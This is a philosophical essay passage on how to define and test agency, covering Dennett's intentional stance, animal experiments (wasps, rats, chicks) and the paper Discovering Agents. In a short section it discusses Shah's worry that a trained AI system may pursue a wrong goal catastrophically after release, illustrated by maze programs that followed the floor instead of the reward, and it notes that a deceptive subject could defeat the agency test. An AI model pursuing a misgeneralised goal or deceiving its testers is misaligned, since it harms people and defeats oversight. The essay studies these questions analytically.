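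Dennett does let the observer choose between some interpretations. Suppose two people, Brown and Jones, interpret a woman called Ella differently. They agree about most of what she will do but disagree about some of it, such as whether she will order the steak or the lobster, or even whether she will take her own life. Each is right often enough to make money by betting, and each treats the failures as noise. Dennett thinks both could have found real patterns, with no further fact to determine which one describes what Ella really believes. The objection is therefore right about the choice between two accounts of her beliefs and desires, which can depend on what the observer needs, but not about agency. It can still be an objective fact that Ella is predictable from the intentional stance.

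### From prediction to unrealised inputs

If the intentional stance can succeed only with a system that would respond suitably to inputs it never receives, then Dennett's account supports the proposal that agency consists in such responses. He does not argue for this link explicitly, but one can construct an argument from things he says:

1. Something is an intentional system only if its behaviour is reliably predictable from the intentional stance.
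2. Predictions are reliable only if they would still have come true had circumstances been somewhat different.
3. Different circumstances would have included different inputs, for which the stance makes predictions too.
4. What the system actually did does not settle how it would have responded to those inputs.
5. Therefore, whether something is an intentional system depends partly on facts about inputs it did not receive.

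The first premise is half of Dennett's definition. The second half, that anything predictable in this way has beliefs in the fullest sense, is much more controversial. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for example, thinks beliefs must also correspond to structures in the brain. The argument does not depend on the second half. A critic could still attack the first premise with the example of a completely paralysed person, who has many beliefs but hardly any behaviour to predict. This is a better objection to a theory of belief than to a theory of agency, since agency is about acting.

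The second premise is the most vulnerable, because the test in *Real Patterns* seems not to require it. A puppet could replay a recording of the plumber's movements over a whole day, among pipes arranged to match. Saying that the puppet wants to stop the water would shorten the description of its movements exactly as much as it does for the plumber's. If a shorter description of its actual movements were enough, the puppet would be an intentional system, even though it would fit the wrong plug if someone widened the pipe.

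But Dennett expects a pattern to predict new data as well as summarise past data. He treats the 900 dots as part of an indefinitely larger body of data, and he asks whether people could make money by betting on what comes next. In a footnote, he says that whoever finds such a predictive pattern has found a causal power, which experimenters can test by manipulating variables. His example is a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in the window. The sign would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer passers-by would believe that lunch was free. Changing the colour of the letters would matter less than changing what they mean. The second premise follows from his test if these claims about interventions are included, but not otherwise.

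The third premise holds only if the observer commits to an interpretation in advance. Someone who expects the mouse to go right because it fears the cat and wants the cheese should expect it to go left when the experimenter swaps the two. An observer who may invent new beliefs after each trial has not committed to an interpretation, as with the lectern in the corridor. Dennett regards inventing beliefs to save an interpretation as a sign that the interpretation is wrong. His example is someone who insists that a woman did not believe her gun was loaded because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates.

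The fourth premise follows from the lamp and button example, where 2,048 policies fitted a single run. It matters less in practice for people, who meet so many different situations in a year that it would be a remarkable coincidence if their good responses didn't depend on what they sensed. The puppet example shows that this can happen with enough preparation.

The argument succeeds, but its conclusion covers only some of the inputs a system might receive. Dennett accepts that the intentional stance fails when people are exhausted or deceiving themselves, much as the design stance fails for an alarm clock in liquid helium. A policy includes an output for every possible history, but the intentional stance requires sensible outputs only within a range that Dennett does not specify.

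### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in the discussion of *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. A common argument about the dangers of advanced AI is that a system may do something new and catastrophic after its release because it is an agent with the wrong goal. Shah questions what this explains if being an agent only means being predictable from the intentional stance. Observers have found the system predictable in the situations they have seen, none of which involved human extinction, and Shah asks why it should remain predictable in the same way in a situation that does.

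The two maze programs that Déletang and colleagues trained show how this can go wrong. In the ordinary mazes, an observer who assumed that both programs wanted the reward pill would have predicted their behavior almost perfectly. Once the floor no longer matched the pill's position, the assumption worked for only one program.

Calling a program an agent does not explain what happened, whether "predictable" refers only to the ordinary mazes or to the new ones as well. In the first case, both programs were agents that wanted the pill, but knowing this did not help predict what they would do in the new mazes. In the second case, only one was an agent, but nobody could have known which without testing both in the new mazes or finding other evidence.

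Shah accepts the intentional stance as an account of the human concept of agency, but he thinks predictions about new situations need another basis, such as knowledge of a system's mechanism, trends in experimental results, or an analysis of what kinds of behaviour training tends to produce. One commenter in the discussion replied that we could require an intentional description to hold in new situations before calling a system an agent. The commenter conceded Shah's main point, that we would need further assumptions about how the system works to expect any description to pass this test.

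Dennett had conceded something similar in 1971. He called intentional theory "vacuous as psychology" because it assumes that a creature is rational without explaining how. He compared the assumption to a loan that theorists must repay by finding the mechanisms that make the creature rational. He thinks natural selection is a reason to expect the strategy to succeed for living things. That reason is strongest in conditions like those in which the species evolved. Training might offer a similar reason for AI systems, but the second maze program had also been trained, and it had learned to follow the floor.

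Defining agency by how a system responds to varied inputs does not avoid this objection. Under this definition, calling a system an agent is partly a claim about how it would respond in new situations. That claim requires evidence about situations in which nobody has observed the system.

### Where the stance and the proposal differ

Both approaches rely on a system's behaviour, and both would distinguish the rock from the plumber despite their similar records. Flexibility also matters in both. A duckling follows the first moving thing it sees after hatching, whatever it is. Dennett remarks that people put "believes" in quotation marks when they say the duckling believes this thing is its mother, and that they hedge more as behaviour becomes less adaptable.

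The intentional stance also requires that beliefs and desires predict the system's responses well, which brings in a standard of rationality and a comparison with other descriptions. The proposal to define agency by responses to varied inputs can omit both, as *Discovering Agents* does in its definition. *Discovering Agents* excludes the household thermostat because it does not adapt, whereas Dennett considers it an intentional system of the simplest kind. McGregor and colleagues stay closer to Dennett and use transducers to define what it means for a goal to fit a policy.

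The approaches also lead to different experiments. To check whether the intentional stance works on the duckling, an observer could watch it for a week and count successful predictions. But if nothing unusual happened that week, the observer would not learn whether the duckling would stop following its adopted mother if following led it farther away from her.

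## Tests that block a route or change an outcome

An experimenter has to interfere to find out what the duckling would do in unusual circumstances. The experimenter can block the usual route to a supposed goal and see whether the animal finds another, or change what an action leads to and see whether the animal still performs it. Psychologists and naturalists ran both kinds of test long before AI researchers took an interest in agency. They repeatedly found that something simpler than the pursuit of a goal could explain a success, and that a failure could have several causes.

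### Iron filings and Romeo

William James (1890), in *The Principles of Psychology*, compares iron filings with Romeo. Filings near a magnet fly straight to it, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card forever and never go round its edge. Romeo also takes the straight path to Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. James draws the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through a pail of water stay trapped under an upturned jar, although a short dip would free them. A frog in the same place swims back down and searches until it gets past the rim.

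James concludes that the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing is in the way, while Romeo has a fixed end and can vary his path to it. James's criterion for the presence of a mind is whether something pursues ends by choosing the means.

The obstacle is essential to the comparison because moving the goal would not distinguish the filings from Romeo. If somebody moves the magnet, the filings fly in a new direction, much as Romeo walks in a new direction when Juliet moves.

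Physiologists had already used obstacles to look for intelligence in frogs. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then cuts off that foot, the frog often uses the left one instead. James reports that Pflüger and Lewes took this as evidence that the frog moves its leg for a purpose. They contrasted the frog with a shotgun, whose right trigger does not fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. Goltz found that frogs with only their cerebral hemispheres removed could often still escape from under a glass bell in water.

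These results rule out a mechanism that connects one patch of skin to only one leg, but not a slightly larger mechanism in which irritation that lasts long enough also sets off the other leg. James does not endorse the argument from the frog's leg. He describes the wiping movements as almost as regular as those of a jumping jack, and attributes them to the arrangement of cells and fibres in the spinal cord.

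An animal can also get round an obstacle by luck. Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) discuss chicks that had to go round a barrier to reach a goal they could see through it. After several failed attempts to get through, the chicks may have wandered at random until they came to the end of the barrier. They could then have followed the sounds and smells of their cagemates. The barrier does distinguish chicks from filings, which never wander, but a chick could get round it without any idea of a route, by wandering when frustrated and heading for its companions when it hears them. Regolin and colleagues suggest watching what a chick does after the goal has disappeared, when it has only its memory to guide it.

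### The Intentional Agency Experiment

A thought experiment called the Intentional Agency Experiment turns James's contrast into a procedure. It starts with a causal model of the world, a subject that can choose among several actions, and a goal G that the subject may have. For each action, the experimenter calculates the probability that G is achieved if the subject takes that action.

Suppose the subject is a plumber, and G is that the water stops. She can plug the pipe, stuff it with a rag, wrap it in tape or kick it. These actions give G probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

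1. In the first round, the plumber chooses among all four actions. If she doesn't choose the plug, the experiment ends, and the experimenter concludes that she does not have the goal. If she does choose it, the experimenter tells her that the plug will certainly fail.
2. In the second round, the rag is the best remaining action. If she chooses it, the experimenter tells her that it will fail too.
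3. In the third round, she has to choose the tape over the kick.

A fourth round would test nothing, because only one action is left. The more rounds a subject passes, the more agency it has with respect to G.

A subject that chose at random among the remaining actions would pass all three rounds with probability 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24, and would pass three-eighths of a round on average. If a subject passed the whole procedure three times in a row, an experimenter could rule out random choice fairly confidently, because a random chooser would do so with probability 1/13,824.

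However, a device with the fixed list "plug, rag, tape, kick" would pass every time. To catch it, the experimenter has to change the causal model. Suppose the pipe is made of soft lead, so that a kick stops the water with probability 0.95 and a plug with probability only 0.2. The device still starts with the plug and fails in the first round. A device could still pass this test with stored answers, because there are only 24 ways to rank four actions. It would need one list for each ranking and a way to tell which ranking fit the new pipe.

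Telling the subject that an action will fail can also separate a goal from its usual means. Imagine a second plumber who earns a commission on every plug she fits and doesn't care about the water. She passes the first round but fails the second, because she fits the plug even after hearing that it won't stop the water. For this to work, the information must change only what she believes about the plug's effect on the water, as though an all-powerful being would step in at the last moment to keep the water running. If she took it to mean that all her plugs were faulty, she might also worry about her commission.

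The experiment's inventor admits that real subjects can't always find the best action, and would let them pass with one nearly as good or give them more time to think. The inventor also accepts that the test would fail on a subject that knows about it and wants to deceive the experimenter.

A more basic difficulty is that a plumber who wants to stop the water may choose the rag first because she wrongly thinks it works better than the plug. The experimenter would then conclude that she does not have the goal. In *How to read minds in behavior* (1991), Bennett describes the same problem in animals that the man under the tree illustrates in people. To deal with it, the experimenter assumes that the subject knows the causal model and believes what she is told. Several rounds also help, because a mistaken belief that explains one choice may not explain the next. In *How is Cognitive Ethology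 Possible?* (1990), Bennett similarly argues that researchers need to study whole classes of sensory inputs because they can't interpret a response to a single one.

### What the rock could have done

A critic of the Intentional Agency Experiment asked how it can distinguish a rock from an ant. A rock placed anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, as though it wanted to get there. The experiment's inventor had said that a rock has no possible actions, but the procedure only records what a subject does. It can't distinguish a rock that can only roll from one that could float but "decides" to roll. The critic thought that people settle such questions using physics. They see nothing that would allow the rock to float, so they infer that floating was never an option.

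The inventor replied that actions exist only within a suitably coarse-grained model of the world, one that leaves out most of the physical detail. In a complete and deterministic description, even a human being has no alternative actions. A subject has actions only if somebody can present it with a hypothetical situation and get back an answer about what it would do. It isn't enough for the model to leave the outcome open, because a rock balanced on a mountain peak might fall either way and neither fall is an action.

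This excludes the rock, but it also excludes the ant, as the inventor conceded. The original proposal had included a practical version of the test for ants, which was to block an ant's path to some sugar and see whether it goes round. On the stricter account, this only approximates the real test, because if the ant gets over the obstacle, the experimenter has not made its first action fail.

The critic was not satisfied, because the ant differs from the rock in a way that doesn't involve imagining hypothetical situations. An ant has sensors, so an experimenter can vary what it senses and see whether its behavior changes. But a thermostat also has a sensor, and it doesn't consider alternatives.

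The reply is reasonable as a defence of an idealised model, but the experimenter must decide what the subject's possible actions are before the first round, which already assumes that the subject chooses. The experiment can then measure how persistently a chooser pursues G, but it can't be used to tell choosers from rocks.

### The wasp that checks its burrow

Philosophers' favourite example of an animal that fails this kind of test is a digger wasp called *Sphex*. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces how the example spread. In the popular version, the wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to the edge of her burrow. She goes inside to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the check, she drags it back to the edge and checks the burrow again. One experimenter did this forty times,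 and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Dennett used the story for thirty years, and Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

The naturalist Henri Fabre published the original experiment in 1879. He repeated it forty times on one wasp, and the other wasps he tested in her colony behaved the same way. But in a second colony of the same species, the wasps learned after two or three trials to drag the cricket straight in. A third group behaved like the first. Fabre treated the flexible wasps as exceptions, and most people who retold the story left them out.

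Later experiments also gave mixed results. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp that stopped making the extra check after they had moved her grasshopper four times. Baerends found that another species, which hunts caterpillars, could repeat the check up to twenty times before breaking out of the loop. Teschner tested a related species and never got more than three or four repeats. In the most systematic study, Jane Brockmann (1985) tested 31 wasps and tried to move each one's prey to fifteen different positions. Twelve wasps repeated the check all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

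These results refute the claim that all *Sphex* wasps are stuck in an endless loop, but they don't show that the wasps which escape understand what the check is for. The urge to go inside might simply weaken each time the wasp acts on it, which would break the loop without any grasp of the goal. One of Teschner's observations is harder to explain this way. A wasp on a steep slope lost her caterpillar six times because it slid away before she could turn round and grab it. On the seventh attempt, she gripped it by the middle instead of the front, pulled it up above the opening and held it with her legs as she turned. Her change of method is much closer to Romeo climbing the wall, though this is a single observation of one wasp.

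The stubborn wasps do not clearly fail either, because checking the burrow again may be useful, contrary to what the test assumes. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round, so a wasp that skipped it would have to learn a new way of getting the prey in. Brockmann thought the repeated visits were almost certainly adaptive, because prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. The usual procedure also works whenever nobody interferes. Unlike the plumber, the wasp has not been told that her first method will fail and has to infer it from a series of strange events.

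Keijzer also describes a test that these wasps pass. The species Baerends studied looks after several nests at once and inspects each one before bringing more food. Baerends replaced a nest with a plaster model to change the number of caterpillars inside. The wasp adjusted how much food she brought according to what she had found, and kept doing so for the rest of that day and the next. This rules out a fixed delivery schedule, but a rule linking the nest's contents to the amount of food could explain it.

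### Making a reward worthless

Another test for a goal leaves the route open but makes the goal unattractive. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then let the rats eat pellets and made them ill afterwards with lithium chloride injections. Over several rounds, these rats came to eat fewer pellets than a control group that had received the pellets and the illness separately. The experiment tested whether they would also press the lever less.

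Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*, and they usually run the final test without delivering pellets. If pressing still produced pellets, a rat could learn during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without pellets, it can only rely on having already learned that pressing brings pellets and, separately, that pellets come before illness. Adams and Dickinson found that pressing was sensitive to the change in the pellets' value.

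This result counts against a simple theory of habit, in which past rewards strengthen a connection between seeing the lever and pressing it. The theory predicts no change in pressing, because nothing has happened to that connection. The control rats had also been ill, which helps rule out the explanation that illness makes rats sluggish.

Other experimenters trained thirsty rats to make several responses, each of which produced a drink with a different flavour. They then paired one flavour with illness to make it less attractive or, in a second experiment, with sucrose to make it more attractive. In a test without drinks, the rats favoured the responses that had produced the flavour that was now more attractive. A general loss of appetite can't explain a preference between responses. But if each response involved a different device, the sight of a device may have reminded the rats of its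 flavour and attracted or repelled them directly. In that case, they would not need to know that their own action produced the drink.

In 1982, Adams reported that further training makes rats less sensitive to devaluation. A well-trained rat is more likely to keep pressing for pellets it no longer wants. Psychologists usually attribute this to habit. Nelson and Killcross later found that rats given amphetamine before training press out of habit after even a little training.

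An observer who watched only the training sessions could easily miss this, because rats that press for the pellets and rats that press out of habit both get pellets. The later result also means that whether a rat is an agent with respect to pellets can depend on how much training it has had. The same rat may pass the test early in training and fail it later, even though it has become better at getting pellets.

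A rat may also fail the test because it doesn't yet know that the value has changed. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) describe rats that learned to obtain sucrose solution while hungry. If an experimenter makes them thirsty instead, one would expect their desire for the solution to change, and their behaviour with it. Dickinson and Dawson found that this happened only if the rats had already had a chance to consume sucrose solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, an experimenter might have wrongly concluded that the rats had no goal. Mr Jones is in a similar position if nobody tells him that his new grass needs less water.

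### Food that runs away

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) changed how chicks could reach food without making the food less attractive. He tested 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway containing a familiar food cup. A device tracked each chick and moved the cup in the same direction. The cup moved half as far as the chick for 20 control chicks and twice as far for 20 experimental chicks.

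Suppose the cup starts at a distance d from the chick, and the chick walks a distance x towards it. The gap between them becomes:

- d − x/2 for a control chick, which therefore reaches the cup after walking 2d
- d + x for an experimental chick, which therefore drives the cup farther away with every step

An experimental chick could reach the cup only by walking away from it until the cup caught up. From the nearest starting position, the chick had to walk just 7.6 centimetres.

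In each group, the cup alone moved for half of the chicks, while for the other half everything they could see moved with it. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and a trial counted as a success if the chick got to the cup within a minute. The success rates were:

| What moved | Half as far as the chick | Twice as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| Everything visible | 94% | 22% |

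The experimental chicks ran readily, and some ran so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger switched off the tracking device at the end, all four groups succeeded on at least 96 per cent of trials.

The control chicks did well even though their actions had unusual consequences, because they only had to keep walking until they reached the food. A chick that always walks towards food does this anyway, so a system can cope with a change in what its actions lead to without detecting it. The experimental condition is a much better test because always walking towards food produces the opposite result.

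The failures rule out that these chicks chose their direction by working out, or learning, where it would take them. Hershberger offers a simpler account based on feedback. A chick selects something it wants to be near, and its legs then move automatically to reduce the difference between what it sees and what it wants to see. Each step forward normally makes the difference smaller, but in the experimental runway each step made it larger, which produced another step. On this view the chick has a goal but no choice about how to pursue it.

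The averages don't show how widely individual chicks differed. Among the ten experimental chicks whose whole surroundings moved, five never got beyond the nearest starting position, and they averaged less than one success in ten trials. Chick No. 3 succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It stood sideways with its neck stretched up, as though looking above the cup at a piece of glitter tape on the wall, sidestepped until the tape was in front of it, and then lowered its head to eat. If it had stopped in the wrong place, it saw the cup and chased it away, as the other chicks did, but it soon gave up and went back to sidestepping.

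This chick found another means to the same end, which is what James looked for. Hershberger is less impressed because the chick succeeded by not looking at the cup and never learned to reverse its approach. Both descriptions seem fair, since the chick approached visible food in a rigid way but its behaviour as a whole was less rigid.

The experiment is weaker evidence about chicks in general. These birds were a few days old when testing began and had spent most of their lives in small cages. Older birds might have learned to walk away. The runway was also a very unusual place. Hershberger mentions earlier experiments that reversed the feedback from the movements of other animals, including people, and produced similar runaway behaviour. Those cases involved reflexes, but nobody would conclude from them that the people had no goals.

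### Criteria for belief and desire

The rat and chick experiments test different parts of an explanation by beliefs and desires. If a rat presses a lever because it wants pellets and believes that pressing produces them, its pressing should depend on both the desire and the belief. In 1990, Heyes and Dickinson proposed that researchers should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on both in a rational way.

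Their criterion for desire is that the action changes appropriately when the value of the outcome changes. Briefly trained rats meet it when they press less for pellets that have made them ill, while rats that press out of habit do not. Their criterion for belief is that the action changes appropriately when it no longer causes the outcome. Most of Hershberger's experimental chicks failed to meet it because they kept approaching the cup when approaching it drove it away.

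An animal has to meet both criteria because neither a belief nor a desire alone gives it a reason to act. For example, pellets give an animal a reason to press a lever only if it wants them and believes that pressing the lever produces them.

Heyes and Dickinson's criteria are stricter than James's. For James, climbing the wall would show that Romeo wanted to reach Juliet. Heyes and Dickinson would also check whether he stopped climbing in either of two cases: if he no longer loved her, or if he learned that she had moved to another house.

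### Objections to the criteria

Allen and Bekoff objected that no experiment can test a belief by itself. If an animal fails to respond, someone defending the belief explanation can always say that the experimenter changed the wrong thing, as with the thirsty rats. Heyes and Dickinson agree, and they present the criteria as useful in practice, not as a logical proof. They worry more about accepting such explanations too easily. People find it natural to explain a sunflower's turning towards the light by what it wants, so some results must be able to make a researcher give up such an explanation. This seems right, and it is close to Dennett's complaint about inventing new beliefs to save an interpretation. But a failure is still less informative than a success, because an appropriate response counts against a specific rival explanation, such as habit, while a failure may only mean that the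 animal hadn't understood the change.

Allen and Bekoff also defended the chicks by pointing out that Hershberger's experimental chicks got the food on roughly 30 per cent of trials, which might be often enough for a chick to go on believing that approaching the cup works. Heyes and Dickinson answered with an experiment on a pigeon. The pigeon had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever it pecked. It gradually stopped pecking, so the food came back, and it started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

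If the pigeon had been pecking because it believed that pecking produced food, then getting food without pecking should have weakened the belief. Instead, it brought the pecking back. A simpler explanation fits better, which is that the signal attracts pecks whenever food has recently followed it, whatever the pigeon did. This is a good reply for the pigeon, but it is less clear that it covers all the chicks. Those for which only the cup moved improved and then got worse, which looks a little like the pigeon's cycle, but Hershberger thought they were torn between the cup and the tape that marked the right spot. The five least successful chicks hardly ever got the food, so they had little success to restore their approach or to support a belief that approaching worked.

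Another objection is that beliefs may affect behaviour without any reasoning from means to ends. Allen and Bekoff mention the "search image" that helps a predator spot its prey and the "cognitive map" that a bee may use to find its way. Heyes and Dickinson accept that such states may influence what an animal does, but they ask how anyone could tell that a state represents something for the bee, and not just for the scientist studying it, unless the state can guide behaviour that makes sense given what it represents. The objection is stronger against a theory of belief than against a test of agency, because a bee could have a map without choosing anything.

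Allen and Bekoff's remaining complaint is that the criteria take too little account of how animals evolved and where they live. Heyes and Dickinson argue instead that because evolution makes even mindless behaviour suit an animal's natural surroundings, an experimenter can find out whether the animal itself is being rational only by putting it in unnatural ones. Their argument explains why a looking-glass runway is worth building. But the digger wasps show that an experimenter who knows little about an animal's normal life may mistake a useful step for a pointless one.

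The philosopher Stephen Butterfill questions the division behind such criteria in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*. The usual view separates genuinely purposive action, which has to be explained by reasons, from response behaviour, which associations can explain. Butterfill points out that response behaviour mixes reflexes, learned responses and some kinds of instrumental action, and argues that there are at least two kinds of purposive action. The experiments give some support to the idea that a single division isn't enough. A rat that presses out of habit and a chick that chases its food away both fail to meet the criteria, but the rat keeps working for something it no longer wants, while the chick wants the food and can't change how it tries to get it.

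## Agents as systems that adapt when consequences change

Heyes and Dickinson would credit an animal with a belief about what its action does only if the animal adjusted when the action stopped working. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, similarly defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper also describes experiments for finding the agents in a system and what each agent wants, and proves that the experiments give the right answer under five assumptions.

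### The mouse on the ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse has to choose without knowing where the cheese is this time.

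A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways. Either it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or it slips and the cheese is on the left. Its chance of success is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds the rest of the time, with probability 0.30, so the mouse should go right. Now suppose somebody starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, so that q = 0.1. The chance of success from choosing right falls to

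0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

A mouse that knows about the change and wants the cheese will turn left. A change in the ice can have the same effect, if the floor becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side:

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
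| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Going right is better when p and q are both above one half or both below it. If either is one half, the choice makes no difference. A mouse that always goes right does as well as an adaptable mouse in the first and last rows, so an observer has to change p or q to tell the two mice apart.

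### Variables and their mechanisms

On each trial, the mouse chooses a direction, arrives somewhere, and either gets the cheese or doesn't. Kenton and colleagues call these *object-level variables*. Each has its own *mechanism variable*, which sets how it depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule, the mechanism for its position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese usually is.

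Researchers who build causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, the physical law relating air temperature to altitude is the same in every country, however high its towns are. Moving the cheese does not make the ice more slippery, but it does change the mouse's decision rule, so Kenton and colleagues allow arrows from one mechanism to another. These arrows can run against the order of events. One goes from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule, even though the mouse chooses before it reaches the cheese. This is possible because the mouse has learned from earlier trials where the cheese usually is.

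The timing of a change therefore matters. Suppose the mouse goes through the grid thousands of times and learns only between trials. If the experimenter changes where the cheese usually is for all of the trials, the mouse can take this into account. Kenton and colleagues call this a *pre-policy* intervention, because it comes before the mouse has settled on a rule. In a *post-policy* intervention, the experimenter waits until the mouse has settled on a rule and then puts the cheese on the left for a single trial. The mouse can't know this, so it goes right as usual. An experimenter who made only this kind of change might conclude that the mouse didn't care about cheese.

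### Ends and means

The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, although the mouse wants only the cheese. To separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it merely uses, Kenton and colleagues mark some of the arrows between mechanisms as *terminal*. An arrow from the mechanism of an outcome to the mechanism of an action is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- The action's mechanism still responds to the outcome's mechanism when the outcome has no further effects. This indicates that the outcome matters for its own sake.
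- The action's mechanism stops responding when the action has no effects. This indicates that the system was responding because its action made a difference.

The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule meets both conditions. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so there are no further effects to remove. The other condition holds because, if a moving floor carried the mouse left or right at random whatever it chose, the mouse would have no reason to change its choice when somebody moved the cheese.

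The arrow from the ice is not terminal. If a coin toss decided whether the mouse got cheese, regardless of where the mouse ended up, a mouse that wanted only cheese would have no reason to care how slippery the ice was.

### The two algorithms

Algorithm 1 is a procedure for finding all the arrows by experiment. The experimenter takes two variables, holds all the others fixed, changes one of the two and checks whether the other responds. The mouse example has six variables, counting the mechanisms, and therefore 30 ordered pairs. The experiments reveal seven arrows:

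- from the mouse's choice to its position, and from its position to getting the cheese
- from each of the three mechanisms to its own variable
- from the slipperiness of the ice to the mouse's decision rule, and from the cheese's usual place to the mouse's decision rule

The experimenter then checks which of the arrows between mechanisms are terminal.

An experimenter must test each pair of variables with more than one set of values for the others. With p = 0.5, for instance, the mouse has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves, so an experimenter who tried only that value would miss an arrow. In a discussion of the work, co-author Zachary Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs grows at that rate, but the number of combinations to try for each pair can grow much faster. If every variable has two possible values,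 each pair requires up to 16 combinations in a model with six variables and up to 262,144 in a model with twenty.

Algorithm 2 uses the terminal arrows to identify the agents. A variable is a *decision* if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism. It is a *utility*, something an agent cares about for its own sake, if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

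The mouse example has one terminal arrow, from the cheese to the decision rule. The mouse's choice is therefore classified as a decision, getting the cheese as a utility, and the mouse's position as a chance variable. In a row of dominoes, no mechanism responds to any other, so there are no terminal arrows and therefore no agents.

### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

According to Theorem 1, Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 finds every decision and utility and assigns them to the right agents if five assumptions hold.

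1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one decision and one utility.
2. However the experimenter changes the mechanisms, every agent responds optimally. In every situation, it chooses whatever gives it the highest expected utility, given what the other agents do.
3. Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch between equally good rules for no reason.
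4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows pointing to them.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way, and the agents can take this into account.

The mouse example illustrates the main step of the proof. If the experimenter removes the ice and always puts the cheese on the right, an optimal mouse goes right. If the experimenter then always puts the cheese on the left, the mouse goes left, so its rule responds to the cheese's mechanism. This response disappears if the experimenter stops the mouse's choice from having any effect, because all rules become equally good and the mouse keeps to the first in its fixed order. The arrow is therefore terminal, and the algorithms correctly label the mouse's choice as a decision. The same method works for longer chains, because the experimenter can make each variable copy the one before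 it until the agent's choice alone determines its utility.

### How much the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to systems that already contain perfect decision-makers, and it shows that an experimenter who follows the procedure can find them. This is a useful check, since a test that failed even on ideal agents would be worthless, but it does not show that whatever passes the test is an agent. The proof relies on the assumption that no terminal arrow points to the mechanism of a non-decision variable, so it assumes that nothing else in the system responds the way agents do.

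Kenton and colleagues say that the algorithms can also find decisions under weaker conditions, though they may then produce false positives. The model must include what the agent cares about, or an intermediate step towards it, and this must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make changes that alter which policy is best, and the agent must be able to respond to them.

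The algorithms do not require a perfect response. If a mouse went to the better side only 80 per cent of the time, its rule would still change when the cheese moved. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also count as an agent, which seems reasonable because avoiding something can be a goal.

Real animals may have more trouble meeting the requirement to stop responding when the action has no effect. A hungry mouse on the moving floor might keep turning towards the side where the cheese usually is, and its choice would then not count as a decision. Although a similar verdict seems right for the pigeon that pecked at a signal whatever the result, it seems wrong for a mouse that wants the cheese and hasn't realised that its steps no longer matter. The assumption of optimal response excludes this case, because under it every agent understands the experiment correctly.

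To test whether a person adapts when consequences change, an experimenter can tell them about the change. With any other system, the experimenter has to guess how it learns and how long it needs. If the system does not respond, it may not be an agent, or the experimenter may have stopped the test too early.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, points out two more limitations of the earlier paper's method. Somebody has to label the mechanism variables by hand, and the method gives only a yes or no answer. The newer paper's measure gives a degree of goal-directedness and covers agents at every level of competence.

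### Thermostats, frozen policies and their makers

Kenton and colleagues count a household thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. The thermostat may seem to adapt over a long enough period, because its manufacturer will replace it with a different model. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. During training, the system changes its policy to collect more reward, so it would have learned a different policy in a different environment. Developers often freeze the policy after training, and a frozen policy does not adapt when the consequences of its actions change. In general, the frozen policy is therefore not an agent, although the training process is. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

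Tom Everitt, another author, applied this to living things in the discussion of a post by Kenton and colleagues. He regards the human spinal reflex as reflecting a decision by evolution, because the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. He thinks the same of an ant's decision to fight for its queen. He suggested the term "proper agents" for systems whose agency is not merely inherited. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but ants probably don't qualify.

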